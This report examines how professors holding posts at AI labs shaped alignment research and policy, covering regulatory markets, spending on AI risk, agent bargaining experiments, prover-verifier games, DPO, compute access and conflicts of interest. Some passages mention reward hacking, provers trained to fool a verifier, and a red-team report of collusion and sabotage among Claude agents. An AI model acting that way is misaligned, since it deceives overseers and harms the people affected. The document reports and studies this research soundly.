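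Hadfield and Clark wanted to solve two problems. Governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and industry bodies that write standards do not answer to voters. Under their plan, elected governments would choose the goals, and competing firms acting as private regulators would work out how to meet them. One of these firms might build software that continually samples a bank's transactions.

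The plan creates a new principal-agent problem, because companies would choose and pay their own regulators and might prefer lenient ones. Licences and audits are meant to prevent this, but they work best when the government can measure the outcome, as it can by counting fraudulent transactions every month. If no AI catastrophe has happened yet, the government would have to judge regulators by indirect measures, and the multitask problem would return. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that regulatory markets would not suit every situation.

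A version of the idea has reached the US Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft covers transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verification organisations. Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives members released discussion draft* (2026) reports that these organisations would need a licence to operate.

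According to Hadfield's website, the draft includes elements of regulatory markets, and she supported it in a newspaper article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The resemblance is clear, but others have promoted similar schemes. Fathom, a non-profit that Hadfield advises, describes a voluntary version in its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, whereas Hadfield and Clark would require companies to buy regulation.

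### Later research and OpenAI's practice

Hadfield has continued to work on norms, often with Hadfield-Menell. In a 2023 study with three co-authors, they found that people judge a comment differently when asked whether it breaks a forum's rule against threats than when asked whether it contains threats. A developer who uses answers to the second question to enforce the rule may train a system that identifies violations differently from people. This result fits the 2018 argument that norms need separate study.

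Her team at Johns Hopkins also trains simple agents in a simulated world that contains a place where they can find out which behaviour their group punishes. According to Hadfield's *Current Research* page, the aim is for agents to look for such a place in any new environment and so learn to cooperate faster.

Other researchers have also applied the principal-agent framework from economics to AI. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) notes that Hadfield-Menell and Simon Zhuang used it in 2020 to study rewards that leave out part of what people want. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) cites the shorter 2019 version of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's paper and applies the framework to groups of AI systems.

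*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), by Wang, Lin and colleagues at Harvard, Microsoft and Boston University, shows that the best reward can differ from the user's real values. In its example, a model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these answers at 1 and 2, respectively. With β = 1, training on those values raises the neutral answer's share to only 23%, while exaggerated rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%. The exaggeration helps because training penalizes moving away from the starting model, rather than because a task is unmeasured. The paper relates its model to contract design but doesn't use that field's tools, so the result supports the general idea without showing that the theory transferred.

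At OpenAI, Hadfield gave talks on norms in 2019 and on regulation in 2021. She also wrote with Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage about cooperation between AI developers, and in 2022 she and OpenAI researchers published a plan for studying the economic effects of AI that writes code. The post gave her co-authors and an audience, but no public evidence links the 2018 paper to a change in OpenAI's training methods or policies. RLHF was already in use, and the paper mentions it as one response to rewards that are hard to write down.

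Hadfield's own assessment also suggests that the labs have not adopted her main proposal. On her research page, she describes the dominant approaches to alignment as attempts to put norms and values directly into models, and calls them "inherently limited". The paper therefore mainly gave alignment researchers a way to frame the problem. It explained clearly why rewards have gaps and led to experiments on norms, but OpenAI is not known to have used a method from it.

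## The economists on leave at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

In 2026 the economics professors Charles "Chad" Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia took leave to join Anthropic, and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago took leave to join Google. Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, on leave from Duke University, had been OpenAI's chief economist since 2024. Jones, Korinek and Imas had all done work that bears on alignment before they moved, but in their new posts they have so far mainly produced research for policymakers.

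### Titles and tasks

Korinek started as an adviser to Anthropic. In June 2025 he was one of ten economists on its new Economic Advisory Council, appointed to guide research and comment on the company's assessments of AI's economic impact, according to Hendrick (2025), in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI’s Economic Impact on New Council*. Anthropic later hired him to lead a study of how transformative AI could reshape economic activity, and announced this when it launched the Anthropic Institute, its internal think tank, in spring 2026 at the latest. Tiku counts him among the hires made since May, so he may have started then.

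Jones joined between May and July. In July he also joined a Federal Reserve task force. He co-leads its group on how AI and other technologies affect productivity and jobs, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. Anthropic told Tiku that he serves on the task force as an independent expert.

Imas is director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Blockchain.News' *Google DeepMind Hires AGI Economics Director* (2026) dates the announcement to 8 May and lists his subjects as labour, the distribution of wealth, and markets. Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026) reported that the company had advertised in January for a chief AGI economist in London. It is unclear whether Imas filled that post.

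Chatterji has written that his team publishes quickly so that policymakers and business leaders can act in time. In 2025 he and his co-authors published a large study of how people use ChatGPT, which found that more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones's most relevant work predates his appointment. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a 2025 working paper, he treated the danger that AI might kill everyone the way economists treat other risks of death. Safety spending leaves people with less to consume now but improves their chances of being alive later.

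In a simplified version of the problem, each person has income y and spends x on safety. The remaining risk of death is δ(x), u measures the satisfaction from consumption, and W is the value of future life. The best x makes this as large as possible:

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) · W

At that point, one more dollar of spending buys exactly one dollar's worth of survival:

−δ′(x) · L = 1, where L = W / u′(y − x)

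The answer depends on the size of the risk, the dollar value of a life (L), how quickly spending lowers the risk, when the danger will arrive, and whether people care about future generations.

Jones began with a rough calculation. If a life is worth $10 million, close to the figures US agencies use, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than annual US output per person, which is about $86,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or nearly 6% of output per person. Jones concluded that spending about 5% of GDP a year could be justified if the money was effective enough. For comparison, he estimated that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to counter a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

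The effectiveness of the money matters a great deal. Suppose that no amount of spending can remove more than half of a 1% risk:

δ(x) = 0.01 · (½ + ½e^(−x/k))

A higher k means safety costs more. If L stays at $10 million, the best total to spend is k · ln(50,000/k) dollars per person. If k is $20,000, this is about $18,300, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.7%. Spread over ten years, the spending is about 2% of output per person. But if k is $50,000 or more, the best amount is zero, because even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of survival.

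In Jones's full model, most combinations of assumptions he tried justified spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even if people cared nothing about future generations. This is a strong argument for taking the problem seriously, but nobody has measured how much a dollar of alignment research reduces the risk. A lab also can't use the model to choose which research to fund. The calculation is for a whole country, and a company that pays for safety gets only a small part of the benefit, so it has reason to spend less than the model's optimal amount. No frontier lab seems to have reported using the model to set its safety budget.

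### Direct and social alignment

In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Korinek and Avital Balwit, who later became chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, applied the idea to AI in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022). A system has direct alignment if it does what its operator wants, and social alignment if it also serves the other people it affects.

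For example, an AI assistant might book tables at five restaurants and cancel four at the last minute. If this is worth $10 to the user and costs the restaurants and other diners $15, the assistant is directly aligned but not socially aligned. Cancellation fees totaling $15 would help, because the user would then lose $5 on the extra bookings and no longer want them. Better training in following instructions would not help, since the assistant already does what the user wants.

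Korinek and Balwit argued that the two problems need different solutions. Direct alignment is mainly the technical problem of getting a system to pursue its operator's goals reliably. Social alignment involves conflicts between people, so it also requires governance. They proposed enforcing existing norms on developers and operators, and designing new norms that apply to AI systems.

The distinction exposes a gap in RLHF. A person who compares two answers normally judges how well they serve the user, not how they affect the diners who can't get a table. Labs partly make up for this by training models to refuse harmful requests, but they didn't need the theory of externalities to do that. The theory could add a way to weigh harms too small to justify a refusal. To use it, a developer would have to estimate those harms and decide whose losses count, which is as contentious as choosing a voting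 rule.

### Agents that bargain for people

Even direct alignment can be hard when an AI agent negotiates for someone. *Lessons from Alex Imas* includes markets in which people delegate choices to AI agents in its list of his research subjects. Before he joined Google, Imas worked with Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra on *Agentic Interactions* (2025), in which people wrote instructions for agents that then bargained with one another as buyers and sellers. Agents built on the same model got different results depending on who had written their instructions. The researchers call the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency". Instructing such an agent is a principal-agent problem in which the agent has no interests of its own but may still misunderstand what the principal wants.

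Anthropic has run similar experiments with real goods. Its *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which 69 employees each received a budget of $100 and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded in an office marketplace without consulting them. In the version where employees actually exchanged the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

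The company also ran three simulated versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 or on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Participants with Opus completed about two more deals on average than those with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

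People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. If people can't tell that an agent has bargained badly for them, RLHF based on their ratings won't train it to bargain well.

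Anthropic also found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference after adjusting for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. This seems to conflict with Imas's results, but several things could explain the difference. Imas's participants wrote the instructions themselves, whereas Claude's interviews may have evened out differences in how well people express what they want. Instructions can also differ in ways other than aggressiveness. And 69 volunteers trading with colleagues may be too few to reveal a modest effect.

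In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, employees in six offices brought in books to trade, and each had a short chat with Claude about their reading. They also ranked ten books so that the researchers could check how well the agents predicted their preferences. The agents put 61% of pairs in the same order as the employees did, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers then reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

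They concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners, not because they traded badly. This suggests that asking owners better questions might help developers more than training agents to haggle. But the new appointments had little to do with the experiments. Neither Jones nor Korinek is among *Project Deal*'s four authors, and the trading took place before either joined the staff.

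An agent that bargains perfectly for its owner can still harm others, for instance by agreeing with rival sellers to keep prices high. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests the company's models, reported coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in groups of Claude agents. Korinek and Balwit's distinction fits such cases well because a test of one agent with one user could miss them.

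### The scenarios for 2030

The main publication from the Anthropic posts so far, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), models what could happen to the United States economy as AI takes over a growing share of mental work. In the model, automation raises productivity but displaces workers, who then have to look for jobs in other occupations. The table gives results for 2030, as reported in *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026).

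| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that use AI | 4% | 12% | Nearly a third |
| GDP, compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| Unemployment | Little change | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |
| White-collar employment | Little change | About 4% lower | More than 20% lower |

In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Since 45% of an economy 1.32 times as large is about 59% of the original, workers as a group earn roughly what they would have earned without AI, and nearly all the gains go to investors.

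The scenarios leave out recessions, advances in robotics and political opposition to AI. They also leave out catastrophic risks from AI, the subject of Jones's 2025 paper. Omitting those risks is reasonable in a forecast of jobs and growth, but it means his most prominent work at Anthropic so far doesn't develop his work most relevant to alignment.

Anthropic's economic research is meant mostly for readers outside the company. Its *Economics* page describes the team's purpose as helping policymakers and the public prepare for change. Jack Clark, who leads the Anthropic Institute, told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that growth as fast as the extreme scenario's would give governments far more money to support workers. He said, "Policymakers should get ready to spend."

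These economists still draw much of what they tell policymakers from their earlier university research. In *Transformative AI*, his slides for a June 2026 talk at the Bank of England, Korinek listed the Anthropic Institute among his affiliations but stated that his views were his own and based on research at the University of Virginia.

### Steering AI towards helping workers

Anthropic's economists also hope to influence the models themselves. Peter McCrory, the company's chief economist, said in September 2026 that his team wanted to find out whether Anthropic could "operationalize directed technical change", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). Directed technical change is the theory that prices, market size and policy influence which kinds of technology people invent. If wages are high, for example, companies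 have more reason to invent machines that replace workers. McCrory wants to steer AI towards making workers more productive instead of replacing them, but said he didn't know whether this was possible.

Korinek had worked on this question before he joined the company. In *Steering Technological Progress*, he and Joseph Stiglitz argued that when compensating the losers is costly, society may do better to favour technologies that raise the demand for labour. Anthropic cites the paper in its proposals for helping displaced workers. The condition about compensation matters because customers may gain more from a cheaper technology than displaced workers lose. If the winners can compensate the losers, economists don't normally treat the workers' loss, though real, as a reason to block the technology.

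To turn the theory into a training method, Anthropic would need a way to measure whether a model helps workers or replaces them. At the same event, the Harvard economist Jason Furman asked which of these applied to a model that replaced his research assistant. McCrory answered that it would help Furman and displace the assistant. A developer who looked only at Furman's conversations with the model would see only the benefit to Furman.

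Anthropic already sorts conversations with Claude into those where people hand it a task and those where they work on the task with it. But training a model to collaborate more could just make it ask more questions, without saving any jobs. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time, told Tiku that data on chatbot use can't show whether an AI agent is about to replace a worker, but watching a company redesign its workflow can.

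Product decisions may be easier to change than training. An advertisement for an Anthropic economist, which Teal reposted as *Research Economist, Economic Research*, lists work on the economic effects of the company's decisions about computing power, products and prices. Anthropic could, for example, charge less for tools that help workers check and improve their own work, without changing the model.

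The most direct link to training is Anthropic's appointment of Zoë Hitzig, who had worked with Chatterji on the ChatGPT study at OpenAI. Anthropic hired her to connect its economic research to the training and development of its models. Anthropic has not announced a change to a released model that resulted from her work or McCrory's. If it does, the change may owe more to these permanent staff than to the professors on leave, whose known assignments are mostly to study the economy.

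## What the lab posts contributed

The posts in the seven cases ranged from advising to full-time employment, and one of the main contributors apparently had no post. In the table, research experiments alone do not count as use.

| Theory | Post | What the lab supplied | Evidence of use in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Roger Grosse (Toronto): visiting researcher, then staff, at Anthropic | Models of up to 52 billion parameters, their training text, computing power, an engineer | None reported |
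| Extreme value theory | William Fithian (Berkeley): no known post; co-author Grosse at Anthropic | Exact output probabilities, base models, a version of Claude that does not refuse | None reported |
| Probability theory for combining rewards | Victor Veitch (Chicago): research scientist at Google DeepMind | PaLM 2 models, an internship for the first author, colleagues who had studied reward hacking | None reported; OpenAI trained GPT-5 on a similar rule, perhaps found independently |
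| Social choice theory | Kate Larson (Waterloo): research scientist at Google DeepMind; Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero (LSE): unspecified post there | Contact with work on Nash learning; for the Habermas Machine, paid participants and purpose-built models | None reported in a released model; an open-source library includes Nash learning |
| Game theory of debate | Georgios Piliouras (SUTD): senior research scientist at Google DeepMind | Colleagues who worked on debate; Gemini models for later experiments | Training experiments only |
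| Contract theory | Gillian Hadfield: policy adviser to OpenAI, after the paper | Nothing known for the paper; later, co-authors and an audience | None in training; a draft US bill has elements of regulatory markets |
| Economics of risk, externalities and growth | Charles Jones, Anton Korinek (Anthropic), Alex Imas (Google) and Aaron Chatterji (OpenAI): all on leave | Usage data, research staff, an audience of policymakers | Reports for policymakers; no known change to a model |

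None of the seven cases has a confirmed use in a lab's products. Labs keep some methods secret, so some uses may be unreported, but this record gives little support to the idea that a post reliably gets a professor's work into products. The posts contributed more to research, though how much varied widely.

### What each case needed

A lab post can give a professor computing power, access to a model's internals, money for studies with human participants, and knowledge of the problems practitioners face.

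Only the work on influence functions and extreme value theory clearly needed inside access. Computing the gradients for influence functions requires the training text and the model's parameters, or weights. The work on rare failures, which applied extreme value theory, used the exact probabilities of a commercial model's answers as well as the answers themselves, which anyone can pay for. Hadfield's paper needed no model. The experiments on rewards, voting and debate needed models that the researchers could train, but open models would have worked for most of them.

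Influence functions also needed the most computing power, but perhaps less than the size of the model suggests. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers and found that they could typically use four graphics chips (GPUs) for days at a time. Computing a gradient takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations for 52 billion parameters and 10 million sequences of 512 tokens. Four of Nvidia's A100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would need about five weeks.

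That is longer than most academics can keep four chips, and it covers only one batch of queries. Still, a determined university group could have managed it. The model and its training text were harder to replace, but outsiders could have used the 20-billion-parameter model that the research group EleutherAI had trained on public text and released in 2022.

The Habermas Machine was the only case that needed expensive human studies. If each of its roughly 5,700 participants were paid $12 for an hour, the total would be about $68,000, which a research grant could cover. Labs also release some of the human data they pay for, including datasets from Anthropic and OpenAI that researchers used in the work on rewards and voting.

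Universities may be better equipped than AI labs to run some studies with people. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), experts on AI safety and ethics said that companies and non-profits often lack formal ethics review, which hinders research with human subjects, especially when the risks are high. But companies have large-scale data on how people use AI, which a grant can't easily buy. Chatterji's study of ChatGPT depended on this data.

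### The gap in compute and access

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that Anthropic probably had the equivalent of a million or more. Only 10% of the academics whom Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed had access to any H100s, and 85% had no budget for renting computing power. The survey was small, dates from April 2024, and asked about individual projects rather than whole universities, but even a large error would leave an enormous gap between the labs and academics.

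Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) report in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that companies' share of the computing power in known AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. They estimate that their data cover only 10% to 20% of the world total, but think the overall distribution is broadly representative.

Access to models has narrowed too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, universities produced one, and companies and universities produced five together. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95. The most common form of release, used for 45 of the 95 models, was an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model without seeing its weights.

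These figures don't show how much research the gap prevents. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers accepted by leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, and the study found no strong link between computing resources and whether the work came from a university or a company, but papers that used more computing power tended to get more citations. An earlier survey of more than 500 AI researchers, reported in *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues), found more concern about talent and data than about computing power.

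Both results may understate the problem, because researchers rarely start projects they know they can't finish. Hao and colleagues also had poor data, since only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it used. Four GPUs are evidently enough for much publishable research, including most of the theory in the seven cases. They are not enough to test a method on a frontier model, and outsiders would still lack access to Claude's weights however many GPUs they had.

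### What professors learn from practitioners

Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, joined Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in 2020 through Amazon Scholars, a programme for academics who keep their university posts. They had already published mathematical definitions of fairness and algorithms for enforcing them. In Amazon Science's *Responsible AI in the wild*, they write that they expected to apply this expertise but ran into practical problems they had not known about.

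Much research on fairness assumes that developers know the race, gender or age of the people in a dataset, so they can compare error rates between groups. Recordings for a speech recognition service usually lack these labels, and guessing someone's race from their voice would be a bad idea. The AWS team collected speech from people with many different accents and compared how many words the system got wrong for each accent. It also asked some speakers for their demographic details as a further check.

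Another problem arose after AWS had sold the service. Kearns and Roth imagine a hospital where new imaging equipment hums at a particular frequency. If the training and test recordings contain no such noise, the system may make more mistakes there, and the increase may be larger for some accents than for others. AWS can't anticipate the noise in every customer's building, so a fairness test before release can't show that the service will be fair everywhere it is used.

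They also encountered outsiders who tested AWS's products and publicised the faults. This led them to "bias bounties", contests in which a company invites people to find groups that a model serves badly. In 2022 Kearns, Roth and Ira Globus-Harris proposed an algorithm for such contests. A participant names a group and submits a model that does better on it, and the algorithm adopts that model for the group if it also does better on fresh data.

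Kearns and Roth say the experience changed their research agenda "in healthy ways". They were writing on their employer's website, so they had little reason to dwell on drawbacks, and their subject was fairness rather than alignment. Their examples are still convincing because each involves an assumption that fails in practice. A professor with a speech dataset could have noticed the missing labels without working for Amazon, but problems in customers' buildings are much harder to see from outside the company.

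Among the seven cases, the work on rare failures gained most clearly from this kind of knowledge, since such failures matter most to a company with a huge number of users. But researchers outside the labs can learn about a problem more easily than they can get access to a model. The Alignment Research Center was already working on very rare outputs, and reward hacking was widely known among researchers by 2024 because labs had published examples of it.

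### Ideas from people without a post

A lab post can't be essential for transferring ideas into alignment if labs take up ideas from people they don't employ. Prover-verifier games are a good test of this because Grosse co-invented them before his known work at Anthropic.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a game in which a powerful "prover" tries to make a weaker "verifier" answer yes, whatever the truth, while the verifier tries to be right. In one experiment, the verifier had to find the colour of a plus sign but could look at only part of the image, so it needed the prover to show it where to look. Even a prover that kept practising against the trained verifier could almost never fool it. By contrast, a verifier trained with a cooperative prover accepted every false claim.

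They also proved that an equilibrium gives a reliable way of checking answers if the verifier commits to a strategy first, but that if the prover goes first, its best plan is to send messages with no useful information.

The Toronto paper's four authors listed only two affiliations, the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in the same city. Their funding came from Canadian public bodies and from companies that sponsor the institute. Kirchner, Chen and four colleagues adapted the game at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), which credits the Toronto paper. The two papers have no authors in common.

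OpenAI's version used models from the GPT-4 family and primary-school mathematics problems. The prover sometimes had to write correct solutions and sometimes wrong ones that looked right. When the researchers trained a model only to get correct answers, its solutions became so hard to follow that people given 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately. Training against a small verifier kept the solutions as easy to check as they were at the start. It also made the model more accurate, but not by as much as training only for correct answers.

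OpenAI supplied larger models, more computing power and paid human judges, but no Toronto author needed a post there. The work was research on a single dataset, and OpenAI did not report using the method for a product. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer.

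Direct preference optimization, or DPO, went further. Rafael Rafailov, Chelsea Finn and four colleagues at Stanford published it in 2023. They took the formula for the ideal solution of RLHF, which Veitch and his co-authors later used too, and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + c(x)

The unknown term c(x) is the same for all answers to a request, so it disappears when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one score from another:

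P(A preferred to B) = σ(β · log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β · log(π(B)/π₀(B)))

This is why DPO needs no separate reward model. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled A's probability and halved B's, the formula gives a 53% chance that a person prefers A. If people choose A more often than that, training pushes the two probabilities further apart.

Meta used DPO to train its Llama 3 models in 2024. Finn had worked at Google, but none of the six had a known post at Meta. Meta reported that, for large models, DPO took less computing power than the usual algorithm and performed better, especially at following instructions. Meta's adoption of DPO is a clearer case of use than any of the seven in the table.

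Two contributions from social choice theory had less effect on the labs. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ariel Procaccia's group at Harvard and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis studied reward models that score answers by adding up weighted features. They proved that such a model, when fitted with Bradley–Terry, can rank B above A even when everyone prefers A, and they designed a rule that avoids this. The paper lists no company affiliations, but Procaccia and one of his co-authors had worked on a different project that received one of OpenAI's $100,000 grants for research on democratic input to AI.

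Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon and 11 co-authors argued in 2024 that social choice theory should guide how developers combine conflicting feedback. Their listed affiliations were universities, research institutes and two organisations that build open models, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI, but no frontier lab. Their paper preceded the *Jackpot!* paper by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, and university researchers also found the link between RLHF and the Borda count, so the general idea did not depend on a post at Google DeepMind. No frontier lab is known to have changed its training because of either paper.

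These four examples are a biased sample, since ideas that labs ignored are harder to find. Nobody has counted how many proposals come from people with and without posts, so it is impossible to say whether a post improves the odds of adoption. But comparing the examples suggests that some ideas spread because they are easier to adopt. DPO replaced a complicated procedure with a simpler one that had the same aim, and any engineer could test it on an open model. Adopting voting rules would require a lab to change the aim itself, which is a harder decision whoever proposes it.

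### Substitutes for a post

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the best substitute for most purposes. Hao and colleagues found that the Llama family was the most widely used in the papers they studied. Some developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models, also release their training data, which influence functions require. According to Stanford HAI, the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3.1 matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its 64 GB of weights fit on one 80 GB chip.

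Professors can also train small models themselves. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated that four A100s could train a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch in 18 days, although a 6.9-billion-parameter model would take 170 days. Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. Influential texts differed greatly between Anthropic's smallest and largest models, so a university that had studied only the smallest would have missed the difference.

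Labs also offer researchers free or discounted access to their commercial models. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined ten academic access programmes as they stood in September 2026. Six were run by frontier labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly gave out credits or user accounts. These would let a professor run experiments on a model's answers but would not normally let them compute gradients or examine the training data. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that outside testers may also need information about the model and enough time to study it.

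An award does not always lead to research. Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, won a 25-user workspace for a scientific team, but university policy required a review of AI tools, even free ones. Eighteen days after the request, the only response was an automatic ticket. This is one person's experience, but six of the ten programmes did not state how long access would last, so delays could use up part of an award.

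Public computing resources help with a different shortage, and at their present scale they can't reproduce a frontier lab's experiments. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the government awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, which is about $35 million every six hours. The comparison is rough because the award pays for operating the resource, not for buying all its chips.

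It may also do little for the universities that need it most. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive US universities were about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

Fellowships offer regular contact with people who work on the problems, which chips and credits can't. Anthropic's fellowship, announced in December 2024, pays researchers for several months, gives them a mentor from the company and covers computing costs. It suits students and people changing careers better than professors with courses to teach. Fellows mainly use open models and public interfaces, so they get little inside access.

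The closest substitute for a lab post, in research on a lab's own models, is a co-author who works at the lab. Fithian had one at Anthropic. The professor doesn't have to change employers, but the lab still decides which outsiders it works with and what they can see.

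## Conflicts of interest

A lab post gives professors access that outsiders lack, but it gives them a stake in the company whose systems they study. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* adopts a definition by Michael Davis and Andrew Stark, under which people have a conflict of interest if they have to exercise judgement for others and have an interest that tends to make that judgement less reliable. A referee whose daughter is playing has a conflict of interest even if every decision is fair.

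The most obvious interest in a dual post is money. Matthews (2018) reported in *Is the academy too close to Silicon Valley?* that companies paid experts on autonomous systems three to five times what a university would. Labs may also offer shares or stock options. If a professor owns $2 million of a lab's shares and publishes a finding that lowers the lab's value by 1%, the professor loses $20,000. A professor on a fixed consulting fee would not lose money directly, but the company might not renew the contract.

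A professor's duties to a company can also conflict with their duty as a scholar to report what they find. Morrisett and colleagues heard of company agreements that limited what professors could disclose, which put the professors at odds with their universities' codes.

Students have the least power to protect themselves. A supervisor may steer them towards problems that suit the company's products, and the company may have first rights to the students' work. Morrisett and colleagues heard of students who quietly complained that they saw little of their supervisor because they weren't working on the company's problems.

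The company also benefits from the professor's reputation for independence. Tiku writes that academics keep some of their authority as outside experts after a company hires them. Officials may give a report on AI and jobs more weight if its author still has a chair at Stanford, even though that author works for the company and has to judge whether the data support a conclusion it would like.

### The dispute over Facebook's split posts

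In July 2018 Facebook announced that it had hired more professors to build up its AI labs, under an arrangement it called dual affiliation. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was also a professor at New York University and spent 80% of his time at Facebook.

Ben Recht and Alexei Efros of Berkeley and David Forsyth of the University of Illinois argued in a blog post, *You Cannot Serve Two Masters*, that splitting time between a university and a company harms students and holds back research and innovation, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018). An 80/20 split leaves one day a week for the university. For a professor with five doctoral students and no other duties, that is about an hour and a half per student.

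LeCun defended the split posts by saying that the professors would go on teaching, supervising students and publishing. Facebook (2018) also promised millions of dollars to their universities, so that they could spend less time raising money. LeCun told GeekWire that the company took only one or two people from each university and was "not too possessive" about intellectual property. Fortune (2018) reported that he also argued that such posts were new only to computer science, and that law and medicine had long had them.

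Law is only a partly reassuring example. In *Another Hat*, the law professor Michael Dorf (2008) discussed his own affiliation with a law firm and acknowledged that some scholars probably avoid subjects on which their views would hurt a client. He thought the benefits of legal practice outweighed this drawback, and added that he was not easily deterred himself.

Medical professors who also treat patients normally have no stake in a particular drug. A professor with a post at an AI lab more closely resembles one who tests a drug while working for its manufacturer. Medicine is stricter about such ties than computing is. Morrisett and colleagues point out that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* requires much fuller statements of authors' financial interests.

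Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, suggested an even split between company and university as a compromise. Every critic Axios interviewed preferred that companies pay for professorships, fellowships and grants. Two years later, other critics objected to that kind of funding.

### The comparison with tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. In 1954 American tobacco companies began to fund outside research through a body later called the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 the council had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this research was good, but the people who chose the projects, often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking and looked for studies that blamed lung cancer on something else, such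 as keeping birds. The motive became public only through lawsuits in the 1990s.

To find out how common company money was in computer science, Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for ties to 14 companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI. "Any tie" in the table includes past jobs, consulting, internships and funding for a doctorate.

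| | Yes | No | Unknown | Share of known cases | Share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All professors, research funding or awards | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% |
| All professors, any tie | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47% |
| AI ethics, research funding or awards | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% |
| AI ethics, any tie | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65% |

They also found that 10 of 17 commentaries on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science* had at least one author with such a tie.

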